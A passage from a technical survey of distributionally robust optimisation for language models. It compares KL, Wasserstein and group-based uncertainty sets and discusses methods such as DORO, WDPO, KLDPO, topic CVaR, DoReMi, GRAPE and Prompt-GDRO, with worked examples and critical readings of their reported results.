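Because it assumes so little, the method needs a lot of data. With n examples in d dimensions, the guaranteed gap to the best achievable value of this objective shrinks only like n^(−1/(d+1)). Halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data in 10 dimensions and about 2 quadrillion times as much in 50, while text embeddings often have several hundred dimensions. Duchi and colleagues found much better results in simulations, where marginal DRO beat both average-loss training and joint DRO even in 50 dimensions, once there were more than 1,000 examples. But only one of those 50 dimensions mattered for the outcome, which is unlikely to be true of real text. The matrix B is another obstacle, since it has n² entries, or 10 billion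 for 100,000 texts.

Their language experiment was small. It used 1,989 human ratings of how similar two words are, with the difference between the two word vectors as the input. They report good performance on unseen subpopulations, but word pairs are very different from documents.

The same text may also get a different label after the shift, as with a slur that one community has reclaimed. Duchi and colleagues allow for this with a bound δ on how much an unobserved factor, such as the writer's community, can change the expected loss on an input. At δ = 0 the method is marginal DRO, and as δ grows it approaches joint DRO. The modeller has to choose δ because it can't be estimated from the data.

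### Trimming the highest losses

A more direct way to deal with bad text is to discard it. At each training step, DORO (Zhai and colleagues) sorts the batch by loss, drops the fraction ε with the highest losses, and applies CVaR or the chi-squared set to the rest. It makes a new selection for every batch, so no text is permanently excluded.

If ε is 1% on the toy corpus, trimming removes exactly the garbled text, and CVaR at α = 0.1 falls from 2.6 to 1.9. If ε is 5%, trimming also removes almost half of the reviews, and at 10% it removes all of them. The method can work only if bad text has higher losses than neglected text and the modeller can estimate fairly well how much bad text there is.

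Zhai and colleagues prove that the loss on the worst group of the clean data is at most the larger of three times the trimmed CVaR and (3σ/α)√(ε/(1 − ε)), where σ² bounds the mean squared loss. This guarantee is quite weak. On the toy corpus with ε = 1%, the bound is at least 3.7, while the actual loss on reviews is 2. The practical results were better, with trimming raising CVaR's worst-group accuracy on a dataset of online comments from 63.9% to 68.0%. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises the algorithm for having no convergence guarantee and shows that it can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

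Some recent methods reverse the weights. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one called Dr.DPO, which trains a language model on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. Let ν be the probability the model currently gives to the recorded preference. The pair's weight is proportional to ν^(1/β), so pairs that contradict the model count for less. At β = 1, a pair with ν = 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with ν = 0.1.

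This method takes its form from KL-based DRO but trains on a favourable distribution instead of the worst one. Kuhn and colleagues note that such optimistic versions of DRO reproduce many estimators from robust statistics, which deals with outliers. On the toy corpus, weights proportional to exp(−ℓ) practically eliminate garbled text, but they also cut reviews from 9% to 3.5%. The method assumes that high-loss texts are noise, while ordinary DRO assumes that they have received too little weight in training, and each assumption is wrong for part of the corpus.

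*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) avoids the choice by basing its exponential weights on how well each training example fits a reference distribution, rather than on loss. Examples that fit better get more weight. This seems more promising for separating reviews from garbled text, provided the modeller has a suitable reference.

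### KL weights in language-model training

Work on large language models in 2025 and 2026 has mostly used the KL set, probably because its weights are easy to compute. Jin and colleagues apply it to spans of tokens within a batch instead of whole texts. They fix the radius and solve for the temperature at every step. Fixing the temperature instead would make the set shrink during training, because if all the losses halve, τ = 2 has the effect that τ = 4 had before.

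*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) applies KL weights when training a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave. Its method, Warden, either learns the strength of the reweighting along with the model or recomputes it for each batch. A version without this adjustment did substantially worse. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses the KL dual to learn from preferences, and bounds the gap between the worst-case loss on a finite sample and its true value.

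These methods reweight the examples that the training procedure supplies. Two of them work within a batch, so their sets can contain only the spans or attacks in that batch.

### Text outside the training data

None of these three sets contains a distribution that gives weight to a text missing from the training data, no matter how large the radius is. With N distinct training examples of equal weight, every reweighting has a KL divergence of at most log N nats from the training distribution (13.8 nats for a million examples), so enlarging a KL set beyond that radius adds nothing.

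The model may still do better on some new texts. For example, putting extra weight on the British texts in a corpus will probably help the model with British texts it has never seen. This improvement comes from generalisation, so the corpus must contain some British texts to learn from.

The reversed set, KL(p‖q) ≤ κ, admits new text, but far too freely. At a radius of only 0.11 nats, the adversary can put 10% of the probability on any string. Kuhn and colleagues' dual for this set therefore involves the highest loss over everything that could occur. For a language model, this is the loss on the least predictable string anyone could type, which has no upper limit if strings can be arbitrarily long.

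## Sets that alter texts within a distance

Wasserstein sets lie between the two forms of KL set. They allow new texts, but the farther a new text is from the existing texts, the less probability it can be given.

### The cost of turning one corpus into another

Let c(z, z′) be the cost of changing text z′ into text z, which is zero if the two are the same. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is

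W(q, p) = min over π of E_π[c(z, z′)],

where π is a plan that pairs texts from q with texts from p and uses up all the probability on both sides. The distance is the average cost per text under the cheapest plan.

Suppose half of a corpus reads "I liked it" and the other half reads "The plot dragged". A second corpus has "I enjoyed it" in place of "I liked it". If distance is the smallest average number of words changed per text, the two corpora are 0.5 apart, because half of the texts need one changed word and the rest need none. Matching "I liked it" with "The plot dragged", and "The plot dragged" with "I enjoyed it", would change 3 words per text.

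The uncertainty set of radius ρ contains every q with W(q, p) ≤ ρ. The radius limits only the average change, so at ρ = 0.1 the adversary can change one word in 10% of the texts or five words in 2% of them.

These sets handle changes in the proportions of different kinds of text badly. If it takes 200 word edits to turn a news story into a review, moving the toy corpus to an even split of news and reviews requires an average of about 80 edits per text. A set large enough to include this shift also contains versions of the corpus in which 80 words of every text have changed.

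### The cost decides what is plausible

The radius limits how much change the set allows, and the cost function determines which changes count as small. Training treats any low-cost change as a plausible shift, whether or not anyone would write the resulting text.

The table compares four costs on changes to the sentence "I liked it". The last column represents each token as an embedding vector with an equal share of the text's weight, as in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Contextual Relations* (2026). The distance between two texts is then itself a Wasserstein distance, the cost of moving one set of vectors onto the other. The column gives the share of weight that must move, counting each word as one token and ignoring capitals.

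| New text | Word edits | Allowed by a synonym list | Paraphrase | Weight that moves between embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I enjoyed it" | 1 | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| "I hated it" | 1 | No | No | 33% |
| "I did not like it" | 3 | No | No | 60%, a third of it only from "liked" to "like" |
| "It was right up my street" | 6 | No | Yes | 83% |

Replacing a word with "enjoyed" and replacing it with "hated" each count as one word edit, so any radius that allows one allows the other. The adversary will choose whichever gives the higher loss.

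Embedding distance has a similar problem, because words that occur in similar contexts, as opposites often do, tend to have similar vectors. Suppose unrelated words are at distance 1 and "liked" is 0.1 from "like". The distance from "I liked it" to "I did not like it" is then 0.42, while the distance to the idiom that means "I liked it" is 0.83. A radius large enough to change every "I liked it" into the idiom could also change every one into "I did not like it". If the vectors carry no information about word order, "I liked it, not her" and "I liked her, not it" are at distance zero.

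A synonym list excludes antonyms, but it also excludes most of the ways people rephrase things. If it ignores context, it can produce nonsense, such as changing "It tasted like soap" to "It tasted enjoy soap". A distance based on paraphrase comes closest to what one would want, but it needs a person or a model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, which is the measure of meaning that Michel says is missing.

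Errors in the cost matter more because the label usually stays fixed. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, suggest an infinite cost for changing a label, so that the adversary can alter only the input. If the cost is low enough for the adversary to change "I liked it" to "I did not like it", the new sentence keeps the label "positive", and the model learns to ignore the negation.

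The cost need not be a distance in the mathematical sense, and *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) deliberately uses costs that are not. For text, a modeller could assign a low cost to typos, a slightly higher cost to synonyms and an infinite cost to added negations. Someone would have to write those rules, and the rules would cover only the changes that person thought of.

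### Changing one text at a time

Searching over all distributions in the set looks hopeless, but the problem splits into a separate search for each text. Sinha and colleagues replace the fixed radius with a price γ per unit of cost:

max over q of { E_q[ℓ(z; θ)] − γ W(q, p) } = E_p[φ(z₀; θ)],

φ(z₀; θ) = max over z of { ℓ(z; θ) − γ c(z, z₀) }.

The adversary edits a training text z₀ to maximize the model's loss minus a penalty for the edits. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 per word edit and the model's loss on an unedited review is 0.2. If the best single edit raises the loss to 1.0, the loss minus the penalty is 0.5. If three edits raise the loss to 1.6, the difference is only 0.1. Of these three options, the single edit gives the highest value, so the model trains on the review with that edit.

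The price and the radius are connected by

max over q with W(q, p) ≤ ρ of E_q[ℓ] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_p[φ] }.

Any penalty γ gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss at every radius. If γ is 0.5 and the average of φ is 0.5, the loss on distributions within radius 0.2 is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6. The bound holds only if the adversary has found the best change to each text.

For images and other continuous inputs, Sinha and colleagues find that change by gradient ascent, which moves the input in small steps that raise the loss. If the loss is smooth and γ is high enough, the inner problem has a single peak and the search is easy. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as average-loss training. The method works only for fairly small changes, because larger ones need a lower γ, which brings back the many peaks. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard for networks with the common ReLU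 activation, which is not smooth.

### Moving embeddings instead of words

Words are discrete, so there is no gradient to follow from "liked" to "enjoyed". Methods usually perturb the embeddings instead, which are the vectors a language model first turns tokens into. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) adds a perturbation δ to the prompt's embedding h, with a penalty of (γ/2)‖δ‖², and runs a few steps of gradient ascent before each update of the model.

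A short calculation shows what this does. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding. For small δ the adversary maximises

ℓ + g·δ − (γ/2)‖δ‖²,

and the best choice is δ = g/γ, which adds ‖g‖²/(2γ) to the loss. Training on perturbed embeddings is therefore close to average-loss training with a penalty on steep gradients. The penalty makes the model less sensitive to small movements of its input. Other common regularisers have similar interpretations, as Kuhn and colleagues note.

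A perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no sentence. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens, each with one vector of 768 numbers, and a gradient step from one of these vectors will almost never end exactly on another. If the step is shorter than half the distance to the nearest other token, rounding to the closest token gives back the original text, so small perturbations add no new sentences to the set. Larger perturbations may round to new tokens, but nothing ensures that the resulting words fit together.

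The training may still be useful, because a model whose output changes little around "liked" may also treat "enjoyed" the same way. But the DRO guarantee doesn't cover this generalisation unless the set extends as far as the vector for "enjoyed".

### A transport set and a KL set on the same task

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, applied both kinds of set to preference data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on prompts with two answers each and a label for the preferred one. Let r⁺ be the log-probability of the preferred answer under the model, minus its log-probability under a fixed reference model, and let r⁻ be the same for the rejected answer. The loss is

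ℓ = −log σ(m), with m = β(r⁺ − r⁻) and σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)).

At the start, the model equals the reference, so m is 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the preferred answers.

People differ in what they prefer, and Xu and colleagues want the model to work for users whose preferences differ from those in the data. Their sets contain joint distributions over prompts, answers and labels:

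- **WDPO** minimises the maximum of E_q[ℓ] over all q with W(q, p) ≤ ρ.
- **KLDPO** minimises the maximum of E_q[ℓ] over all q with KL(q‖p) ≤ ρ.

Neither maximum is practical to compute exactly for a large language model. For WDPO, Xu and colleagues use a theorem that replaces the worst case with

mean loss + ρ √( (1/n) Σ ‖∇ℓᵢ‖² ),

where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The theorem assumes a radius that shrinks like 1/√n as the data grow. For KLDPO, they give each pair the usual exponential weight of a KL set, with temperature τ.

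Xu and colleagues also give a proof, for a simple log-linear model, that the parameter error of both robust methods shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of training examples. Halving this error bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for DPO. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* points out that the proof skips a step when it applies a result for fixed parameters to parameters chosen from the data. Its own analysis of a related method gives DPO's faster rate. All these results apply to the exact worst case, not to the approximations used in training.

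### The preference shifts and the results

The most controlled test used GPT-2 and a reward model that scores texts for emotions. The training labels came from a mixture of 10% anger and 90% fear, and the evaluation moved gradually towards anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the mixture changed, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed fairly stable. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* reran this test and found only "modest improvements" over DPO.

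Another test used Llama 3.2 1B and ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers on 19 qualities such as honesty and verbosity. Xu and colleagues trained on equal mixtures of two of these scores and evaluated on five, three of which they had not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five scores for each of the three mixtures.

For the largest test, they generated ten answers per prompt, trained on the pair with the highest and lowest ArmoRM scores, and ran six standard benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent. Where they tried two settings, it shows the one that scored higher on instruction following (IFEval).

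| Model | Method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | DPO, stopped early | 48 | 35 | 8 | 27 | 35 | 17 |
| | WDPO | 52 | 36 | 9 | 25 | 34 | 19 |
| | KLDPO | 56 | 36 | 8 | 26 | 32 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | DPO | 55 | 45 | 8 | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| | WDPO | 62 | 45 | 6 | 25 | 36 | 30 |
| | KLDPO | 74 | 46 | 19 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 62 | 50 | 3 | 29 | 44 | 33 |
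| | KLDPO | 75 | 51 | 22 | 31 | 36 | 37 |

The 8B model has no WDPO result because WDPO's extra gradient computation took too much compute. KLDPO's gains on IFEval and MATH are large, but the 8B baseline looks suspicious because it does worse at mathematics than the 1B model. Jian and Yang also trained the same 8B model using DPO with ArmoRM scores, and got 75% on IFEval and 20% on MATH, almost level with KLDPO. Their data and training length differed, so the comparison is rough, but much of KLDPO's advantage at 8B may come from a weak baseline. At 3B, their DPO model reached 21% on MATH, slightly above KLDPO, but only 62% on IFEval.

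These benchmarks also provide little evidence about the uncertainty sets. They test following instructions and solving mathematics problems, which are different tasks from predicting which answer somebody prefers, and nobody has shown that the benchmark distributions lie inside either set.

### Does the training still match the stated sets?

The match is reasonable for KLDPO. The weights have the right form, but training fixes the temperature instead of the radius and computes the weights within a batch. The temperatures for the larger models were also very low. At τ = 0.005, a pair whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much weight. Only a few pairs in each batch of 128 therefore have much weight, unless the losses are nearly equal.

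WDPO departs further from its stated set, which includes changes of label. Xu and colleagues take the gradient at the embedding layer, so the adversary can move the vectors of the prompt and the answers but can't change which answer people preferred. The emotion and ArmoRM tests do change these labels. KLDPO can't relabel a pair either, but it can give more weight to pairs whose labels already fit the new preferences.

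The code also drops the square root and uses ρ‖∇ℓᵢ‖² for each pair. Xu and colleagues justify this as an upper bound, which holds only when the mean squared gradient is above 1. Below 1, the penalty is weaker than the stated one. The squared version equals the first-order penalty derived above with γ = 1/(2ρ). It therefore fixes γ, the weight on moving an embedding, rather than the radius, so the set shrinks as the gradients shrink.

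If this reading is right, WDPO should help most when the wording changes. Jian and Yang tested it against DPO on emotion data under several shifts: new proportions of six text clusters, synonyms in the prompts, a new mixture of two rewards, and all three together. The table shows WDPO's accuracy minus DPO's, in percentage points.

| Shift | Qwen2.5 0.5B, average | Qwen2.5 0.5B, worst group | Llama 3.2 1B, average | Llama 3.2 1B, worst group |
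|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster proportions | +0.9 | +2.8 | −1.0 | −2.6 |
| Synonyms in prompts | +1.9 | +5.2 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Preferences | +1.1 | +3.3 | −1.6 | −1.7 |
| All three | +1.6 | +2.4 | −0.7 | −1.5 |

As expected, WDPO performs best relative to DPO under the synonym shift in every column. On Llama, it performs worse than DPO under the other shifts, including the preference shift it was designed for.

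A transport set can include changed preferences if changing a label has a finite cost. Jian and Yang let the adversary flip the label of each pair with probability up to ρ. Flipping a label changes the loss from −log σ(m) to −log σ(−m), which is exactly m higher, so the worst-case loss is

−log σ(m) + ρ max(m, 0).

The DPO loss always falls as the margin m grows, but this loss is lowest at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or 2.9 for ρ = 5%. At ρ = 50% or more, the best margin is zero because the label then carries no reliable information. This set doesn't require moving any embeddings, and every distribution in it consists of real texts.

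In practice, this better-matched set did worse. On Qwen, the version of TPO that only flips labels had a worst-group accuracy of 80.0% under the preference shift, while the version that only perturbs prompt embeddings reached 83.0%. The embedding version also did better than the version that only reweights clusters when the cluster proportions changed (80.4% against 76.8%). Embedding perturbations thus seem to work partly as a general regulariser, so a gain under some shift is weak evidence that the set contained that shift.

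## Sets built from topics, domains and other groups

Groups are a simple way to add information about which shifts occur in practice. Limits on edits or on the weight of single texts carry no such information. The adversary may change how common each group is but not what it contains, so all texts in a group get the same weight, as Hu and colleagues proposed. With ten groups, the adversary chooses only nine numbers, even if the corpus has millions of texts.

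### Topic CVaR

Oren and colleagues built such a set for language models. Every sentence belongs to one topic z, which has share p(z) in the training data. The set contains all topic distributions q with

q(z) ≤ p(z)/α for every topic z,

and training solves

min over θ of max over q of Σ q(z) L(z; θ),

where L(z; θ) is the average loss on topic z. This is CVaR applied to topics instead of sentences. At α = 0.2, no topic can become more than five times as common as it was.

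The topics come from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical model that finds words that tend to occur together. LDA assigns each word of a sentence to a topic, and the sentence goes to the topic with the highest total probability. The researcher chooses only the number of topics. Oren and colleagues used ten because this gave stable clusters of similar sentences.

### Measuring the loss against a baseline

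Some topics are harder to predict than others, whatever the model. Suppose the best possible loss per word is 4.0 on news and 3.0 on reviews, and the current model has losses of 4.1 and 3.6. An adversary that picks the topic with the highest loss will choose news, where the model can improve by only 0.1, over reviews, where it could improve by 0.6.

Oren and colleagues therefore subtract the best achievable loss for the topic:

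ℓ(x, z; θ) = log p(x given z) − log P_θ(x).

The average of this baselined loss over a topic is the KL divergence from the topic to the model. It can't be zero for two different topics, since the model assigns the same probabilities whichever topic is drawn. If news and reviews share no sentences and the model gives news a total probability of m, their divergences are at least −log m and −log(1 − m), respectively. Average-loss training on 90% news leads to m = 0.9, where these bounds are 0.11 nats per sentence for news and 2.30 for reviews. If the set allows all news and all reviews, m = 0.5 minimizes the worst-case loss, and both bounds are 0.69 nats.

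Because the true p(x given z) is unknown, Oren and colleagues train a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one, on every topic and use its average loss as the baseline. A bigram model predicts poorly, but this does no harm if the error is the same size on every topic, because it then cancels out. If the bigram loss exceeds the loss under the true distribution by more on news than on reviews, the baseline for news is too high and the adversary gives news too little weight.

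### One step of the update

For each topic, the algorithm keeps an average of past losses. It ranks the topics by this average and gives each one as much weight as the cap allows, starting with the worst, until the weights add up to 1. Here is one step with α = 0.2:

| Topic | Average loss | Share in training | Cap (share / 0.2) | New weight | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
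| B | 30 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Topic C comes first and gets its full cap of 0.5. Topic A gets the remaining 0.5, leaving none for B. The average loss rises from 35 under the training shares to 50 under the new weights. The model then takes an ordinary gradient step on the next sentence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of that sentence's topic.

These weights can jump whenever two topics change places in the ranking. To keep training stable, Oren and colleagues never set α below 0.2, kept every likelihood ratio at 0.1 or more, and gave recent losses more weight than old ones.

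### Reviews mixed with newswire

In the main experiment, the training data always contained 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews, plus a varying amount of newswire. When reviews made up 10% of the data, there were 4.5 million newswire sentences. The test set contained only Yelp sentences. Since the number of review sentences in training never changed, any worse performance had to come from the added newswire.

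When reviews made up 10% of the data, average-loss training gave a perplexity of 43. Topic CVaR lowered this by 5.5 points, undoing about half of the damage from the added news. A version that was given the source corpus of each sentence did only slightly better than the one using LDA topics. When reviews made up 70% of the data, the added news helped a little, so there was no damage for topic CVaR to undo.

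When reviews made up 10% of the training data, the test distribution was outside the uncertainty set. With α at 0.2, the share of reviews could rise at most fivefold, to 50%, but the test set was all reviews. The 5.5-point improvement is therefore real, but the DRO guarantee does not cover it.

The same is true of a second test, on TripAdvisor hotel reviews. These are often about rooms and locations, while the Yelp reviews are mostly about food, so no reweighting of the training sentences would produce them. Topic CVaR still lowered perplexity by 4 points.

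Oren and colleagues also removed the method's two main components one at a time. Without topics, the method is CVaR over single sentences, and at α = 0.2 its perplexity exceeded 80 for every mixture. They attribute this to worst-case groups made up entirely of disfluent sentences. Without the baseline, training concentrated almost entirely on newswire, which is harder to predict, and performance on reviews worsened as their share fell. The topics mattered more, since the model without them was much worse than one trained on the average loss.

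### Where the garbled text goes

In the toy corpus (90% news with loss 1, 9% reviews with loss 2, 1% garbled text with loss 8), whether topics prevent this collapse depends on which group contains the garbled text. The table uses plain losses without a baseline, and α = 0.09, which is just small enough for the set to include a distribution made up only of reviews.

| Group that contains the garbled text | Garbled text in the worst distribution, α = 0.09 | Worst-case loss | Garbled text if any mixture of groups is allowed | Worst-case loss |
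|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0% | 2.0 | 0% | 2.0 |
| Reviews | 10% | 2.6 | 10% | 2.6 |
| A group of its own | 11% | 2.7 | 100% | 8.0 |

If garbled text counts as news, the news group has an average loss of 1.08 and the adversary picks reviews. The adversary can no longer single out the garbled text, because it can't raise that text's share without raising the share of all news. Even a distribution made up entirely of news would be only 1.1% garbled. The set still contains both plausible shifts, the even split and reviews alone.

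If garbled text forms its own group, the old problem returns. LDA sorts sentences by vocabulary, so stray web-page code could easily form a separate topic, while ungrammatical sentences made of ordinary words would probably be spread over the others. The baseline offers some protection. If no model could get below 7.5 on the garbled text, the baselined loss on that text is only 0.5, and the adversary will choose reviews instead as long as the model could improve on them by more than 0.5.

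### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, dropped the cap and allowed every mixture of the groups. The loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on one group:

max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ) = max over g of L_g(θ).

Topic CVaR has the same set of mixtures once α is no larger than the share of the smallest topic.

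Sagawa and colleagues defined groups using a misleading pattern they already suspected. Their text dataset was MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Negations in this dataset tend to signal contradiction. The researchers crossed the three labels with the presence or absence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", which gives six groups. The smallest, sentences that contain a negation and follow from the other sentence, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Because the groups depend on the label, the set includes distributions in which negation no longer signals contradiction, or even signals the opposite. Groups based on topic alone would include such distributions only by chance.

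The algorithm raises the weight of a group gradually:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η L_g), then rescale so that the weights sum to 1.

If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 1 and 2, a step size η of 0.1 changes the weights to 0.475 and 0.525. After ten such steps, they are 0.27 and 0.73. Sagawa and colleagues found this update more stable than the topic CVaR update in some settings, and it added less than 5% to the training time. For convex losses, they prove that the gap to the best worst-group loss shrinks like 1/√T over T steps, with a bound proportional to the number of groups. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the proof motivates using the method on them but doesn't guarantee the same result.

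### Why group DRO needs regularisation

The first results were disappointing. The table gives test accuracy on MultiNLI for BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018.

| Training | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes over the data | Average loss | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| | Group DRO | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| 3 passes | Average loss | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| | Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% |

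After 20 passes, both models correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group. All group losses were then close to zero, so the adversary's weights had little effect, as Byrd and Lipton had found for fixed weights. After three passes, the model still made mistakes in training, and group DRO could influence which groups those mistakes fell in. This raised worst-group accuracy by 11.7 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points.

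A strong L2 penalty had the same effect on two image datasets but didn't help with BERT. Small groups also overfit more than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group. On bird photographs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. On MultiNLI this multiplies the weight of the smallest group by about 23, and it gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below that of average-loss training. The fixed weights apparently made the model favour the rare group too much, which lowered accuracy on the others. For convex losses some fixed weighting always reproduces the group DRO solution, but Sagawa and colleagues give a non-convex example where none does.

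### Pretraining domains

The training corpora of large language models already come in parts, such as Wikipedia, books and code. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to decide how much of each part to include:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO. The loss of a domain is the amount by which this model's loss exceeds the reference model's, averaged over tokens, with negative differences counted as zero.
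3. Average the domain weights over all training steps, and train a large model on data drawn with these weights.

The reference model has the same role as the bigram baseline. Xie and colleagues use DRO to select the data, but they train the large model on the average loss and discard the robust model, so any worst-case guarantee is lost.

Xie and colleagues tested this on the Pile, a corpus with 22 domains, using small models of 280 million parameters and a large one of 8 billion. Accuracy on five language tasks was on average 6.5 points higher than with the default mixture, and the large model reached the baseline's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Log-perplexity on the worst domain fell from 1.71 to 1.46. All 22 domains improved, although 13 received less data. They suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains both need few examples, and that the others help each other.

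At 1 billion parameters, the discarded model trained with group DRO was worse than the baseline on all 22 domains, and its worst log-perplexity was 2.11, against 1.94 for the baseline. A model of the same size trained on the resampled data reached 1.92. In this test, group DRO did not improve the worst case, which is its aim, but the domain weights it found were still useful. Xie and colleagues suspect that weighting the losses works less well than resampling the data.

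The weights are not very stable. The 280-million-parameter model raised Pile-CC, a collection of web pages, from 11% to 61% of the data, while a 1-billion-parameter model favoured a different web collection. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) plotted DoReMi's weights in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* and found that they swing strongly throughout training. Pretraining usually uses each text only once, so a domain's loss at any step depends on a few new texts. Averaging the weights smooths out the swings but requires a long training run.

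Yuan and colleagues also compared mixtures by training 1-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens and testing them on 13 benchmarks. Their own method, ByDoRe, learns a probability distribution over mixtures, and RegMix fits a regression to the results of small models.

| Mixture | Average accuracy | Computation to find it (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people | 45.8% | |
| Pile-CC only | 47.8% | |
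| DoReMi | 47.9% | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| RegMix | 48.2% | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| ByDoRe | 48.5% | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |

Training on web pages alone gave nearly all of DoReMi's gain. The benchmarks seem to favor web text, so they are a poor test of whether DoReMi protects its weakest domains. ByDoRe tunes the mixture for a validation sample from Pile-CC, so it isn't meant to protect the weakest domains.

In DoReMi, the people who assembled the corpus define the groups, and the set covers changes in each source's share of the text. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, doubt that these sources are meaningful groups for the model. In their plots, the gradients of texts from different sources form separate clusters at first but later overlap. Their method, DoGraph, therefore regroups the texts every epoch by clustering their gradients. A GPT-2-sized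 model averaged 37.9% on nine benchmarks with DoGraph, 36.5% with DoReMi and 35.4% with equal weights. But a method that weights individual examples by their loss reached 37.2%, so much of the gain doesn't depend on having groups. Gradient clusters also have no names, so it is hard to tell what real shift a change in their proportions would represent.

### Target tasks

A developer may care more about what a model will be used for than about where its training text came from. In *GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025), the groups are target tasks, such as science questions and commonsense reasoning. The adversary chooses a mixture of tasks, and the training procedure responds by choosing a mixture of source domains.

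The adversary favours the tasks that improve most slowly. For task n, the rate of improvement at step t is

r_n = (l_n(θ_t) − l_n(θ_{t+1})) / l_n(θ_t).

If one task's loss falls from 4.00 to 3.96, a rate of 1%, and another's falls from 2.0 to 1.9, a rate of 5%, the first task gains weight because its rate is lower. The algorithm then raises the weight of source domains whose gradients would help the tasks with more weight. It updates both sets of weights every 100 steps, which adds about 15% to the gradient computations.

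Fan and colleagues report that GRAPE beat five other ways of choosing the mixture for models of 125 million parameters, with six reasoning benchmarks as targets. GRAPE also produced better language models than the alternatives when the sources were widely spoken languages and the targets were eight languages with little text.

The modeller defines these groups by picking the benchmarks, and the set covers changes in how often each task comes up. An advantage over the sets above is that the target texts need not occur in the training corpus, since samples of them only guide the choice of sources. But this also means that the method uses validation data from the same benchmarks on which it is later tested. The results show that it balances six known tasks well, which is easier than preparing for an unknown one.

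GRAPE's rate of improvement also doesn't account for how far the loss could still fall, because dividing by the current loss corrects only for scale. If 3.95 is the lowest possible loss on the first task, GRAPE will keep raising that task's weight even though its loss can barely fall further.

### Prompts grouped by difficulty

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, group problems by the model's results on them. Their method, Prompt-GDRO, applies to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the model attempts each problem several times and receives a reward for correct answers. Each group contains the problems whose pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight attempts is correct, falls within a given range. A problem moves to another group as the model gets better at it, but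 only after its pass@8 has crossed the boundary by some margin, so that chance results don't move it back and forth.

The algorithm keeps a running average S of each group's loss per prompt and multiplies that group's learning signal by exp(ηS), up to a cap. Using the average instead of the total prevents large groups from dominating merely because of their size.

The gains in pass@8 over the standard method (GRPO) were fairly large:

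| Model | Standard | Prompt-GDRO | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% | 4.9 | 9.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.3% | 63.7% | 7.4 | 13.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.0% | 67.6% | 5.6 | 9.0% |

These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. In a smaller study on the MATH benchmark, worst-group accuracy with a single attempt rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. Group DRO with fixed classes of problems reached 37.7%, so most of that gain didn't require groups that change.

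The set covers a shift towards problems that the current model finds harder or easier. It has some protection against bad data. GRPO compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem, so if all of them fail, as they would when the reference answer is wrong, the problem provides no training signal, however large its weight.

However, the weights are only loosely linked to difficulty. GRPO rescales the rewards so that they average zero for every problem. Just after the model has generated its answers, a group's loss is therefore only a penalty for moving away from the original model. Differences in reward affect the loss only once further updates on the same answers have changed the model. In training, the weight moved mainly to problems with a pass@8 between 60% and 90%, rather than to the group with the lowest accuracy, which the model almost never solved. This may well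 be a good curriculum.

### Demographic terms

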